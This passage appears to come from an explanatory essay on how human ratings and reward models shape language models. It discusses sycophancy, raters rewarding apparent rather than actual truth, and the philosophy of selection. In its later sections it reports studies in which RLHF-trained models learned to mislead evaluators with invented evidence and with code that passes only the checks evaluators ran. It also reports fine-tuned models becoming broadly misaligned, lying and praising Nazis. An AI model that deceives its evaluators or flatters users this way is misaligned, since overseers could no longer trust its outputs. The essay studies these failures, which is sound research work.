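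Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content in the training data explained the lean. Such content made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether false and right-leaning statements might share superficial wording, such as more negations, by training a much simpler model that uses only short sequences of words. This model showed a similar lean on the dataset of everyday facts, which a language model had generated, but not on the other three. Shared wording may therefore explain the lean on that dataset but not most of the result.

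A preference for true statements can't easily explain why left-leaning statements tended to score higher. It might explain the lean on some claims about climate, but the lean was strongest on other topics. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, right-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points lower than left-leaning ones on labour unions, but only about 0.07 lower on climate change. On the death penalty they scored about 0.15 points higher. Disagreements about unions and the death penalty are largely about values.

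Fulay and colleagues did not establish where the lean came from. One possible source is pretraining. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to produce scores, so the reward model starts with the associations the language model learned from its original training text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how the pretrained model that a reward model is built on affects its scores. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".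 When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed.

These reward models came from different developers and had learned from different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained one from Llama and one from Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference in values was largest early in training, then narrowed and stayed roughly constant. Since both reward models learned from the same choices, the raters' preferences can't explain why they differed. The researchers also found the same difference in the underlying language models' word probabilities before any reward training.

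Training on more comparisons reduced the difference. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models, and a reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both after the same number. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team trained them with a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

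This experiment gives the clearest evidence that something other than the comparisons influences a reward model's preferences. Its main limitation is that it mostly concerns one-word answers, which are unlike the responses reward models usually score. It also didn't test political lean. Training reward models from several base models on Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness data would show whether pretraining also explains political lean.

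### Training against known biases

One way to stop a reward model from using a trait as a cue is to train it on comparisons in which the response with the trait is the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither response had the unwanted trait. They had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected response and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response to the altered one.

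This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, without much change in performance on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy.

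The method assumes that the trait is unwanted. In every added pair, the response with the trait loses, and it was already the worse response before GPT-4o changed it. Enough of these pairs will teach the reward model to penalise the trait rather than ignore it. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons differ in jargon and the response with jargon wins 544 of them, the same proportion as in Skywork. Adding 88 comparisons in which jargon loses makes its wins and losses equal, and any more make jargon count against a response. People liked lists, so even making the wins and losses equal for lists would remove a real preference.

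### Causal reward modelling

A second approach doesn't require developers to know which cues the reward model has learned. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Crome. It divides a response's traits into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with quality. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal traits.

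For each question, a language model lists the causal traits and rewrites responses to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To make it ignore spurious traits, Crome also pairs two responses with an unrelated question. If two explanations of photosynthesis appear as answers to a question about tax, both are useless, however long or well organised they are. Training treats the pair as a tie and applies the penalty

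−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The penalty is lowest when the scores are equal, at about 0.69, and rises to about 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The reward model might learn from these ties that irrelevant answers deserve equal scores, but continue to favour length among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues' results suggest that the training does carry over to relevant answers to some extent. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses directly, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5 per cent. Adding the unrelated questions or other kinds of tie worked better than using only the improved and worsened responses.

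Most of the gain over RRM came from comparisons about safety and reasoning. When Srivastava and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry design instead, Crome still had the higher average, but it scored lower than RRM on difficult conversations (65.8 against 69.2 per cent). They also tested the models on inputs changed in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than RRM. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 per cent relative to its RewardBench score, and RRM's fell by 21.5 per cent.

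Crome calls a trait "causal" if a language model judges it relevant to quality, whether or not it caused raters' choices. If raters like lists for their own sake, list formatting caused their choices, but Crome may still treat it as spurious. Whether this counts as a repair depends on whether developers want to reproduce what raters favour or replace it with a different standard.

### The agreement penalty

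Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly. When the user holds a false belief, their method subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

Here A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are again average weights under the base policy, here for agreeing and correcting responses. If agreeing responses have the higher average weight, the penalty lowers it to equal that of correcting responses. Training then leaves the frequency of agreement unchanged. For example, suppose the base policy agrees 30 per cent of the time, β is 1, and the average weights are 2 for agreeing and 1.5 for correcting. Training would raise agreement to 36 per cent, but a penalty of 0.29 keeps it at 30.

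Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one this penalty produces is closest to the policy ordinary training would produce, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was already in the base policy. They didn't test it in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

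The penalty stops agreement from spreading for any reason, including when the reward doesn't favour agreement itself. This would be a mistake for some other traits. In our example with a reward for accuracy alone, length increases only because it is correlated with accuracy, but the same formula would impose a penalty of 0.57 on long responses, and accuracy would reach only 0.66 instead of 0.73. This is much less of a problem for agreement with a false belief, because agreeing is itself the error.

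The method must reliably detect when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, for example when a response presents only the facts that support the user's view. If the detector misses such responses, they are not penalised, and training can make them more common.

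## Whether raters select for truth or for the appearance of truth

The crowd workers who preferred true corrections to persuasive falsehoods may have recognised the truth, or may only have found the corrections more convincing. Ordinary ratings rarely distinguish between these explanations, because true answers also tend to be more convincing. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument, applied to ratings, implies that if true answers were always the convincing ones, there would be no fact about which trait raters selected for.

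### Four properties that usually coincide

A response that makes a factual claim can have four properties that are easy to confuse: the claim is true, the rater believed it before reading the response, it seems true to the rater afterward, and the rater approves of the response. A few invented cases show how a response can have some of these properties without the others.

| Response | True | Already believed | Seems true | Approved |
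|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra as Australia's capital, to a rater who knows this | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Names Sydney, to a rater who thinks it is the capital | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cites an invented court case with a plausible date | no | no | yes | yes |
| Solves a probability puzzle correctly, to a rater who trusts a wrong intuition | yes | no | no | no |
| Pays the rater a compliment that the rater knows is exaggerated | no | no | no | yes |

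A preference for claims that raters already believe can produce sycophancy. A preference for claims that seem true is broader, because it also rewards falsehoods, such as the invented court case, about subjects on which the rater had no opinion.

If raters saw only responses with all four properties and responses with none, exactly the same responses would have each property. The ratings would then be equally consistent with selection for truth, for agreement with existing beliefs and for apparent truth.

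### The argument from coextension

Sober sets out Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument about coextensive traits in four premises. Let T and T* be two such traits, for example truth and apparent truth.

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true. Roughly, if T and T* were uncorrelated, T would become more common and T* would not.
2. If these counterfactuals are true, then either natural selection is an agent with intentions, a "Mother Nature", or there are laws about selection for traits.
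3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is no selection for T without selection for T*.

The second premise is meant to identify what could determine how the traits would fare separately when they have always occurred together. A breeder who had one trait in mind could determine this, and so could a general law. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rule out laws because whether a trait helps an organism depends so heavily on the circumstances. In an earlier article, Fodor used size as one example. There are many large creatures and many small ones, so neither "large is fitter" nor "small is fitter" looks like a law.

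Sober accepts the first premise, with some refinement, and the third, but he thinks the case for the fourth is poor. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun and everything else that has mass, but there are still laws of gravity, which just need many placeholders. His earlier reply to Fodor makes the same point about size, where the supposed laws leave out the environment.

Sober's example of a better generalisation comes from the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and parents produce either all sons or all daughters, there will be selection for producing daughters if males are in the majority. The model supports counterfactuals, but Sober thinks that, carefully stated, it is a mathematical truth, so some philosophers would refuse to call it a law. Sober replies that the argument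 still fails. The second premise is false if laws must be empirical, because a model like Fisher's can then support the counterfactuals without being a law, and the fourth premise is false if laws needn't be empirical.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also demand that such laws state what all cases of selection for a trait have in common. They compare selection for a trait to getting rich, which people do in endlessly different ways and which has no general theory. Sober agrees that little can be said about all cases at once, but a theory can describe many separate conditions, each sufficient for a trait to be selected for. Biologists have models of sex ratio, foraging and cooperation, and each model only has to cover its own subject.

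Sober's main objection rests on his causal definition of selection for a trait, since his opponents accept that scientists can tell causes from correlates. In their own example, if whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient did it by drinking the whisky without the ice, and then the ice water without the whisky. They think this is elementary, yet they deny that natural selection can distinguish the causes of fitness from their correlates. They also ask what mechanism leads from a trait's causing greater reproductive success to there being selection for it. Sober replies that these are the same thing, so no mechanism is needed to connect them, and anyone who accepts that a trait causes greater reproductive success has accepted that there is selection for it.

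Fodor's position is not entirely clear. In a recorded conversation with Sober in 2010, he said the book's main thesis was that there can be no theory of selection for traits, and he denied that the book says there can't be selection for only one of two coextensive traits. Sober quotes several passages from the book that do say that.

### Applying the argument to ratings

The argument's third premise is false at the rating stage, because raters have minds. If an agent's intentions can make the counterfactuals true, then raters who intend to reward truth can select for truth and not for apparent truth.

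A rater's intention to reward truth doesn't determine which properties of the responses produced the choice. If it did, selection for truth would be far too easy to achieve, since a careful rater who meant to choose the true answer but chose one that cites an invented court case would still have selected for truth. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that what a sieve sorts for depends on what its user had in mind, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. The user's intentions do determine which outcome counts as success, but they don't change which property of a particle decides whether it passes through the holes.

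We can test whether raters select for truth or for the appearance of truth by changing one while holding the other fixed. Suppose a response correctly says that a town's library opened in 1911, and the rater has no way to check. If the library had opened in 1912, but the response and the rater's information had been the same, the rater would have made the same choice. Now suppose the response keeps the correct date but surrounds it with spelling mistakes and a contradictory second date. The claim is still true, but it no longer seems true, and the rater is likely to choose differently.

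When raters can't check a claim, they select for apparent truth rather than truth, even if every convincing response in the data happens to be true. If a response gave a library's opening date and the rater had a history of the library to check it against, changing the date would change the rater's choice. The rater would then be selecting for truth about the date.

A reward model has no intentions, so when it scores the responses the argument applies in its original form, but a concession in Fodor's earlier article is enough to answer it here. In a passage that Sober quotes, Fodor accepts that a toy with round holes selects for roundness even if all the round marbles are red, because the structure of the mechanism makes the counterfactuals true. A reward model also has a definite structure, and developers can run it on any text.

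### What the frog snaps at

"True" and "apparently true" may both correctly describe what raters reward, in which case we don't have to choose between them. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether frogs were selected for catching flies or for catching small, dark, moving things.

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the standard example. A leopard frog can't see well enough to tell a fly from a pellet. Whenever a small dark thing moves past at a certain distance and speed, the frog shoots out its tongue. This worked because, where frogs evolved, enough of the small dark moving things were flies. (Frogs eat other things too, but philosophers simplify.)

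Some philosophers hold that a state in an animal's brain represents whatever the mechanism behind it was selected for detecting. They have to say whether the frog's mechanism was selected for detecting dark moving specks, flies, food or something else. Many have tried to decide this using Sober's distinction. They argue that the mechanism would not have evolved if the specks had not been flies, but that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism for detecting red triangles. They conclude that the frog represents flies. Others use the same reasoning to conclude that the frog represents food, because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was.

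In 1995 the philosophers Goode and Griffiths argued that this reasoning supports too broad a conclusion. If food had not improved frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By the same reasoning, the frog represents a "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that every other animal with a representation that evolved by selection would also represent a "fitness-enhancing thing".

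Goode and Griffiths traced the mistake to treating descriptions at different levels as rivals. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and Sober's test correctly distinguishes selection for warmth from mere selection of heaviness. But applied to "warm" and "fitness-enhancing", the test implies that there was no selection for warmth, which is absurd. The coat enhances fitness by being warm, so the second description supplements the first. In the same way, they thought, neuroanatomists can correctly describe the frog as detecting dark specks while ecologists correctly describe it as detecting flies.

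Artiga rejects this diagnosis. The clearest examples of properties at different levels are pairs like red and coloured. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so we can't state one of the two counterfactuals that Sober's test requires. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, and a dark moving thing may not be a fly, so we can apply the test to these properties.

Another reason he thinks the argument about frogs misuses Sober's test is that all the candidates were causes. The frog's ancestors benefited because the specks were dark and moved, because they were flies, and because flies were nutritious. Sober's test separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, so it can't pick one cause from several.

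According to Artiga, the philosophers who apply the test to frogs also change its structure. Sober keeps everything else fixed and asks whether the same outcome would follow. These philosophers instead ask what other mechanism frogs would have evolved if flies had been different. The answer depends partly on whether other animals with the right proteins were poisonous or too fast to catch. But it is hard to believe that what a frog represents today depends on the speed of prey it never ate.

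### Levels and causes in ratings

Goode and Griffiths's diagnosis fits some descriptions of what raters reward. If a rater who knows the date of a treaty rewards a response that gives it correctly, we don't have to decide whether the rater selected for the right date or for truth, because giving the right date is one way of saying something true.

Truth and apparent truth are not related in this way, because neither guarantees the other. The table at the start contains a falsehood that seemed true and a truth that seemed false. Artiga's first point therefore applies, and we can't settle the matter by saying that the two are the same thing described at two levels.

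His second point applies to only some ratings. When a rater can check a claim, its truth may make it seem true, and its seeming true may lead the rater to approve. Both properties are then causes of approval, so there is selection for both. When the rater can't check, only apparent truth is a cause, and Sober's test easily distinguishes the two.

His warning about changing the outcome also applies here. We can't learn what influenced the raters in this training run by asking what the model would have learned if convincing answers had usually been false. The developers might then have noticed and hired experts or given raters more time, so the question is about a different training run.

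When raters judge responses, success means being approved, so approval isn't a third candidate trait alongside truth and apparent truth. Saying that there was selection for approval amounts to saying that being approved causes responses to be approved. The same could be said of any response that won, whether it won by being correct, flattering or short, so it doesn't explain why any of them won.

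Artiga would not say that warmth and fitness are at different levels, because a coat could be warm in a place where warmth is a disadvantage. He admits that fitness is probably not the best example, since philosophers disagree about what kind of property it is. Goode and Griffiths could also answer that warmth in the Arctic does enhance fitness, and that we always describe fitness relative to an environment. In the same way, seeming true is one way for a response to earn approval from raters who reward what seems true to them. Either way, "selected for approval" is not a discovery about the ratings. (To say that a trained model seeks approval is a different claim, about the model's dispositions, and it could be false.)

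### From truth to approval

When raters can partly tell truth from falsehood, being true makes an answer more likely to appear true, and appearing true makes raters more likely to approve of it. Because raters can't respond to truth they don't see, it may seem that only the effect of appearance on approval matters.

Suppose 80 per cent of true responses and 30 per cent of false ones seem true to raters, and that raters approve of 90 per cent of the responses that seem true and 10 per cent of the rest. They then approve of 74 per cent of the true responses and 34 per cent of the false ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. But among the responses that seem true, they approve of 90 per cent whether or not the response is true.

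Philosophers say in such a case that apparent truth screens off truth from approval. In general, A screens off B from C if, once we know A, learning B doesn't change the probability of C, while learning A does change it even when we already know B:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A), but P(C | A and B) ≠ P(C | B)

Among true responses, raters approve 90 per cent of those that seem true and 10 per cent of those that don't, so approval still depends on apparent truth when truth is held fixed.

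The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon used screening-off to argue that natural selection acts directly on an organism's phenotype (its observable traits) and only indirectly on its genes. If two animals have the same phenotype, differences in their genes don't affect their chances of reproducing. By the same reasoning, raters select directly on how true a response seems and only indirectly on whether it is true.

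*Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (Sober, 1992) examines this argument. It also examines Brandon's use of screening-off to settle whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and his suggestion that an event that screens off another explains the outcome better. The problem is that in any simple causal chain, a later link screens off an earlier one. The phenotype screens off the genes because it comes between them and reproduction. Similarly, a rater's decision to click on the left-hand answer screens off everything about that answer, including how true it seemed. But we wouldn't conclude that the answer's qualities played no part in its success, or that the decision to click explains the rating better than they do.

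Brandon (1994) answered Sober's criticisms one by one in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection*. Hitchcock (1997), in *Discussion*, argued that screening-off fails to show that selection acts on the organism. In a reply also titled *Discussion* (1997), Brandon maintained that differences in reproductive success should be explained by differences in phenotype rather than in genes, and that the two counterexamples brought against him fail.

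Whether truth or the appearance of truth better explains ratings depends on what we want explained. If a false response won, it won because it seemed true. To explain why true responses won 40 points more often than false ones, we also have to explain why they seemed true more often, and their truth may be part of the answer. So screening-off shows that truth affects ratings only through appearance, which is compatible with selection for both truth and its appearance.

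Even if raters judge true responses to be true more often than false ones, truth may have no effect on their judgments. The model's familiarity with a subject could make its responses both true and fluent, and raters might respond only to the fluency. The same percentages could then result from selection of truth without selection for it. To tell these cases apart, we would have to make some of the responses false without changing their fluency, and see whether as many raters still judge them true.

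### Changing the text and changing the rater

We can test a rater by taking an accurate response and either rewriting it to make it false or keeping the text the same and changing what the rater knows. The two tests can seem to give opposite results for the same rater.

Two tests of whether raters select for truth can give conflicting results. In the first, we replace a true claim with a false one that is just as convincing. If the rater approves of it as readily as before, we conclude that there was selection for apparent truth and not for truth. In the second, we show the rater a pair of responses from which they earlier chose the false one, and an expert tells them which is correct. If the rater changes their mind, it seems that they were selecting for truth.

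These results don't conflict. The first is about what makes a rater with this much knowledge choose a response, and the second is about what the rater wants, which affects the choice only as far as the rater can recognise it. A rater who enjoys being agreed with might ignore the note. This difference matters to developers because better information would improve the choices of a rater who wants true answers, but not those of a rater who wants agreement. But training uses only the choices raters made, so a rater's wish for true answers doesn't by itself make the model more truthful.

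Even if we change only the text, the result depends on which falsehood we use. A clumsy error would cost the response its win, and a subtle one would not. Sober's definition ties selection for a trait to a particular population, which suggests that we should use the kinds of error that the base policy really makes. If 30 per cent of those errors are convincing, as in the example, then truth has an average effect on approval, provided that it is what makes the true responses seem true. The size of the effect is

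effect of truth on approval = (a₁ − a₀) × (s₁ − s₀)

where a₁ and a₀ are the approval rates for responses that do and don't seem true, and s₁ and s₀ are the shares of true and false responses that seem true. Here it is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percentage points. Changing what the rater knows changes s₁ and s₀, as these three raters show.

| Rater | True responses that seem true | False responses that seem true | Approval of true responses | Approval of false responses |
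|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an answer key | 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Has some relevant knowledge | 80% | 30% | 74% | 34% |
| Has no means of checking | 55% | 55% | 54% | 54% |

Each of the three raters approves of 90 per cent of what seems true to them and 10 per cent of what doesn't. But selection for truth is strong with the first rater, weaker with the second and absent with the third.

If raters approve more of what seems true to them, and being true makes a response more likely to seem true, then there will be selection for truth. This is a generalisation of the kind that Sober finds in biology. Like Fisher's model, it follows from its assumptions without support from data. Whether the second condition holds for a particular group of raters judging particular questions is an empirical matter.

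### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Training changes the population of responses, and this can weaken selection for truth. The following figures illustrate this for the middle rater in the table. They come from the exact solution for the trained policy, with a tilt strength of 3 and a reward model that gives one point to every response that seems true and zero to the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
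|---|---|---|
| Responses that are true | 50% | 71% |
| Responses that raters approve | 54% | 87% |
| False responses that raters approve | 34% | 82% |

The model has become more truthful, but raters now approve of most of its mistakes because training has removed nearly all the unconvincing ones. Before training, a true response was 40 percentage points more likely to be approved than a false one. The gap is now only 7 points, because nearly everything the model writes seems true. A further round of ratings from the same people would therefore favour truth much less than the first did.

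The figures are worse for questions the model can't answer. If the base policy is always wrong on a question, the proportion of true responses stays at zero, but raters' approval still rises from 34 to 82 per cent. On a set of such questions, the model would seem to be improving quickly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something like this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks that are hard to judge quickly, namely questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both have a way to establish the right answer, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, and compared these judgements before and after the model went through RLHF.

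After training, people were more likely to judge the outputs correct, but the outputs were not correct more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 per cent on QuALITY and 18.3 per cent on APPS.

The researchers had not instructed the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the human evaluators ran.

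These changes are good evidence that training favoured apparent truth over truth. Politeness or good formatting might also raise approval, but neither would easily explain programs that fail only on tests the evaluators didn't run. However, the experiment compares a model before and after training, and does not vary one property of a response at a time. It also doesn't separate the effect of people's judgements from the effect of the reward used in their place during training. The time limit matters too, because with a full day for each program, evaluators could have run more tests, and some programs that had seemed correct would no longer have seemed so.

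The models in this study are old, and the size of the effect may differ in later ones. It should depend more on how far the tasks exceed what raters can check than on how old the model is.

### Ratings given after the consequences

A frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it, so frogs that often make this mistake leave fewer offspring. But a rater who approves a false answer in an ordinary comparison loses nothing, and the record is the same as if the answer had been true, so a false answer that looks true to the rater wins just as a true one would.

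One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with a certain feature, and the assistant falsely says that a particular model has it. The customer will probably be pleased if asked to rate the advice immediately. If the customer rates the same advice after taking the television home, it will no longer seem true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that an immediate rating depends on the rater's prediction of the outcome, which the model's advice can influence. A model can therefore earn a better rating by making the rater more optimistic, without improving the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so their method shows the evaluator a plausible simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

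They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. Models trained on hindsight ratings served users' real interests substantially better than models trained on immediate ratings, including in evaluations with human participants. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the benefit doesn't require perfect simulations, and can remain even when the outcomes come from the model's own picture of the world.

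In the earlier formula, hindsight lowers s₀, the share of false responses that seem true at the moment of rating. It changes what raters know, so it helps only if they care about what they learn. The improvement suggests that evaluators in these settings did care, and that they had rewarded false assurances because they believed them and did so less once they could see the result.

The method works best when a falsehood has consequences that the rater will notice. A missing feature on a television is easy to notice, but someone who receives a wrong date for a treaty may never find out. Luck also affects outcomes, so a customer who happens to get a faulty television may mark down accurate advice. Raters who judge by outcomes also reward good outcomes, which is not quite the same as rewarding truth. If an assistant falsely tells a diner that a restaurant's chef trained in Paris, and the diner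 enjoys the meal, the advice will still get a high rating afterwards.

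## The dispositions behind the rated text

Suppose that raters know the answer to every question they judge, so they always prefer true responses to false ones. There is then selection for truth among the responses. But training changes the model's weights, which also affects how the model responds to questions nobody rated. Raters see the text of a response but not what in the model produced it. Rewarding true answers may therefore strengthen a disposition that produces true answers only when the rater would recognize a false one.

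### Two dispositions, the same answers

A model might be disposed to say what is true or to say what the rater will accept. Both dispositions lead to "Canberra" when a rater who knows the capital of Australia asks for it, but they lead to different answers when the user is sure that it is Sydney. If the rated prompts include no such cases, both dispositions produce the same rated responses. An experimenter can separate truth from apparent truth by rewriting a response, but can't separate the two dispositions this way, because either could have produced the same text.

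We can use the exact solution for the trained policy to see what reward does in this case. Imagine that the base policy first picks a disposition at random and then responds accordingly. Training then changes the share of each disposition:

new share of a disposition = old share × m / Z

where m is the average of exp(β r) over the responses that the disposition produces. Let a true answer earn 1 and a false one 0, with a tilt strength of 2, and add a third disposition, guessing, which gives the true answer half the time.

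| Disposition | Before | Average weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 20% | 7.39 | 25.5% |
| Say what the rater will accept | 30% | 7.39 | 38.3% |
| Guess | 50% | 4.19 | 36.2% |

Guessing becomes rarer, but the ratio between the other two dispositions stays at two to three. Neither a larger β nor a million more ratings of the same kind would change that ratio. Swapping one disposition for the other would leave the reward unchanged. So there is selection of both dispositions and selection for giving the true answer, but no selection for anything that distinguishes the two dispositions.

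Real ratings probably include some prompts where the disposition to tell the truth and the disposition to say what the rater will accept lead to different answers. On those prompts, the answer that the rater will accept gets the higher rating by definition. Ratings can therefore favour the disposition to tell the truth only when the other disposition misjudges the rater, for example by flattering someone who dislikes flattery.

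### Which disposition changes most easily

A real network doesn't store its dispositions as separate shares. Training adjusts weights, and the same adjustment may have a large effect through one disposition and a small one through another. Let u and v be the strengths of the dispositions to say what is true and what is acceptable, and suppose that on the rated prompts

log-odds of a true answer = u + 2v

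The factor of 2 means that a given change in v affects the answer twice as much as the same change in u. On unrated prompts where the truth is unwelcome, the second disposition works against the first:

log-odds of a true answer = u − 2v

The strengths u and v both start at zero, so the model tells the truth half the time on both kinds of prompt. Following the gradient on the rated prompts raises v twice as fast as u. When u reaches 0.5 and v reaches 1, the log-odds on the rated prompts are 2.5, and the model tells the truth 92 per cent of the time. On the unrelated prompts the log-odds are −1.5, and it tells the truth 18 per cent of the time, even though raters rewarded only true answers.

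If the factor of 2 belonged to u instead, the same training would raise truthfulness on the unrated prompts to 82 per cent. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from how the network was arranged before anyone rated it.

The general mechanism is the counterpart of pleiotropy, in which one gene has two effects. When training makes a response y to a prompt x more probable, it also changes the probability of a response y′ to some other prompt x′. For a small update, the change is

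change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × (r − expected r) × [∇ log π(y′ | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where η is the size of the step. The dot in the brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The result is positive if, on balance, the weight changes that favour one response also favour the other. A well-scored response then makes y′ more common too, even though no rater or reward model ever judged y′.

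Collecting more responses to the rated prompts does not directly protect against this, because none of them is a response to x′. The usual penalty for departing from the base policy does not directly protect against it either, because it measures the departure only on the training prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to imitate insecure code, without using human raters. The data contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure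 code for teaching.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to preference training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini on code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice, with one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced substantial misalignment in many of the domains. The effect was stronger in a version of the model with no safety training, but this difference did not appear when the researchers trained models by imitation. This is some evidence that a model's starting tendencies matter more when it learns from its own responses.

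This experiment shows that a single number per response is enough to produce the effect, but the graders were language models with written instructions, so it doesn't show what human ratings do. In their imitation experiments, Wang and colleagues also found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice, and raters are most likely to miss subtle errors. However, training on ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

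Surprisingly, a model can learn to be harmful in general when its training data only required harm in one domain. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that this happens because the general change is easier to make. Models can learn the narrow behaviour, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In an earlier report of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers trained models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. They had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains, which ordinary training does not include.

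Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is also fairly predictable. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close a model's representation of each of 822 test prompts was to its representation of the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. For each combination they reported the network layer with the best correlation, which makes the result look stronger, though many other layers showed the same pattern. We would expect something like this from the formula for shared weights, since prompts that a network represents similarly probably also have similar gradients.

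The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found a hitchhiking trait, answer length, in their own experiment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and retraining on risky advice made the model misaligned again. Other reports of rapid recovery, including Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples were enough, need the same check.

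### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose a more general account of what else training selects when it rewards a response. They start from the fact that a model must imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, which they call personas, to predict human writing. They argue that later training mostly determines which persona the model plays as the assistant.

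The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about that character. Characters who would have given the response gain weight and those who would not have given it lose weight:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character would give this response

Suppose a model gives 90 per cent of the weight to a conscientious programmer and 10 per cent to a malicious one. If the conscientious programmer would insert an unrequested security flaw 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent, a single example of such a flaw raises the weight of the malicious programmer to 85 per cent. In actual training, one example has a far smaller effect. A malicious programmer is also likely to express unpleasant views, so the model comes to express them even though they were not in the data.

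This adds a source of correlation beyond the rated responses and the raters. If two traits go together in the people and characters of the pretraining text, rewarding one also brings the other. *The persona selection model* describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then claimed, in answer to an unrelated question, that the United States had 38 states. If the account is right, raters who reward flattery may also get other habits of flatterers, including insincerity on subjects they never rated. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to deny knowing confidential instructions it has been given will make it more willing to lie elsewhere, and they recommend training it to say that it can't disclose them.

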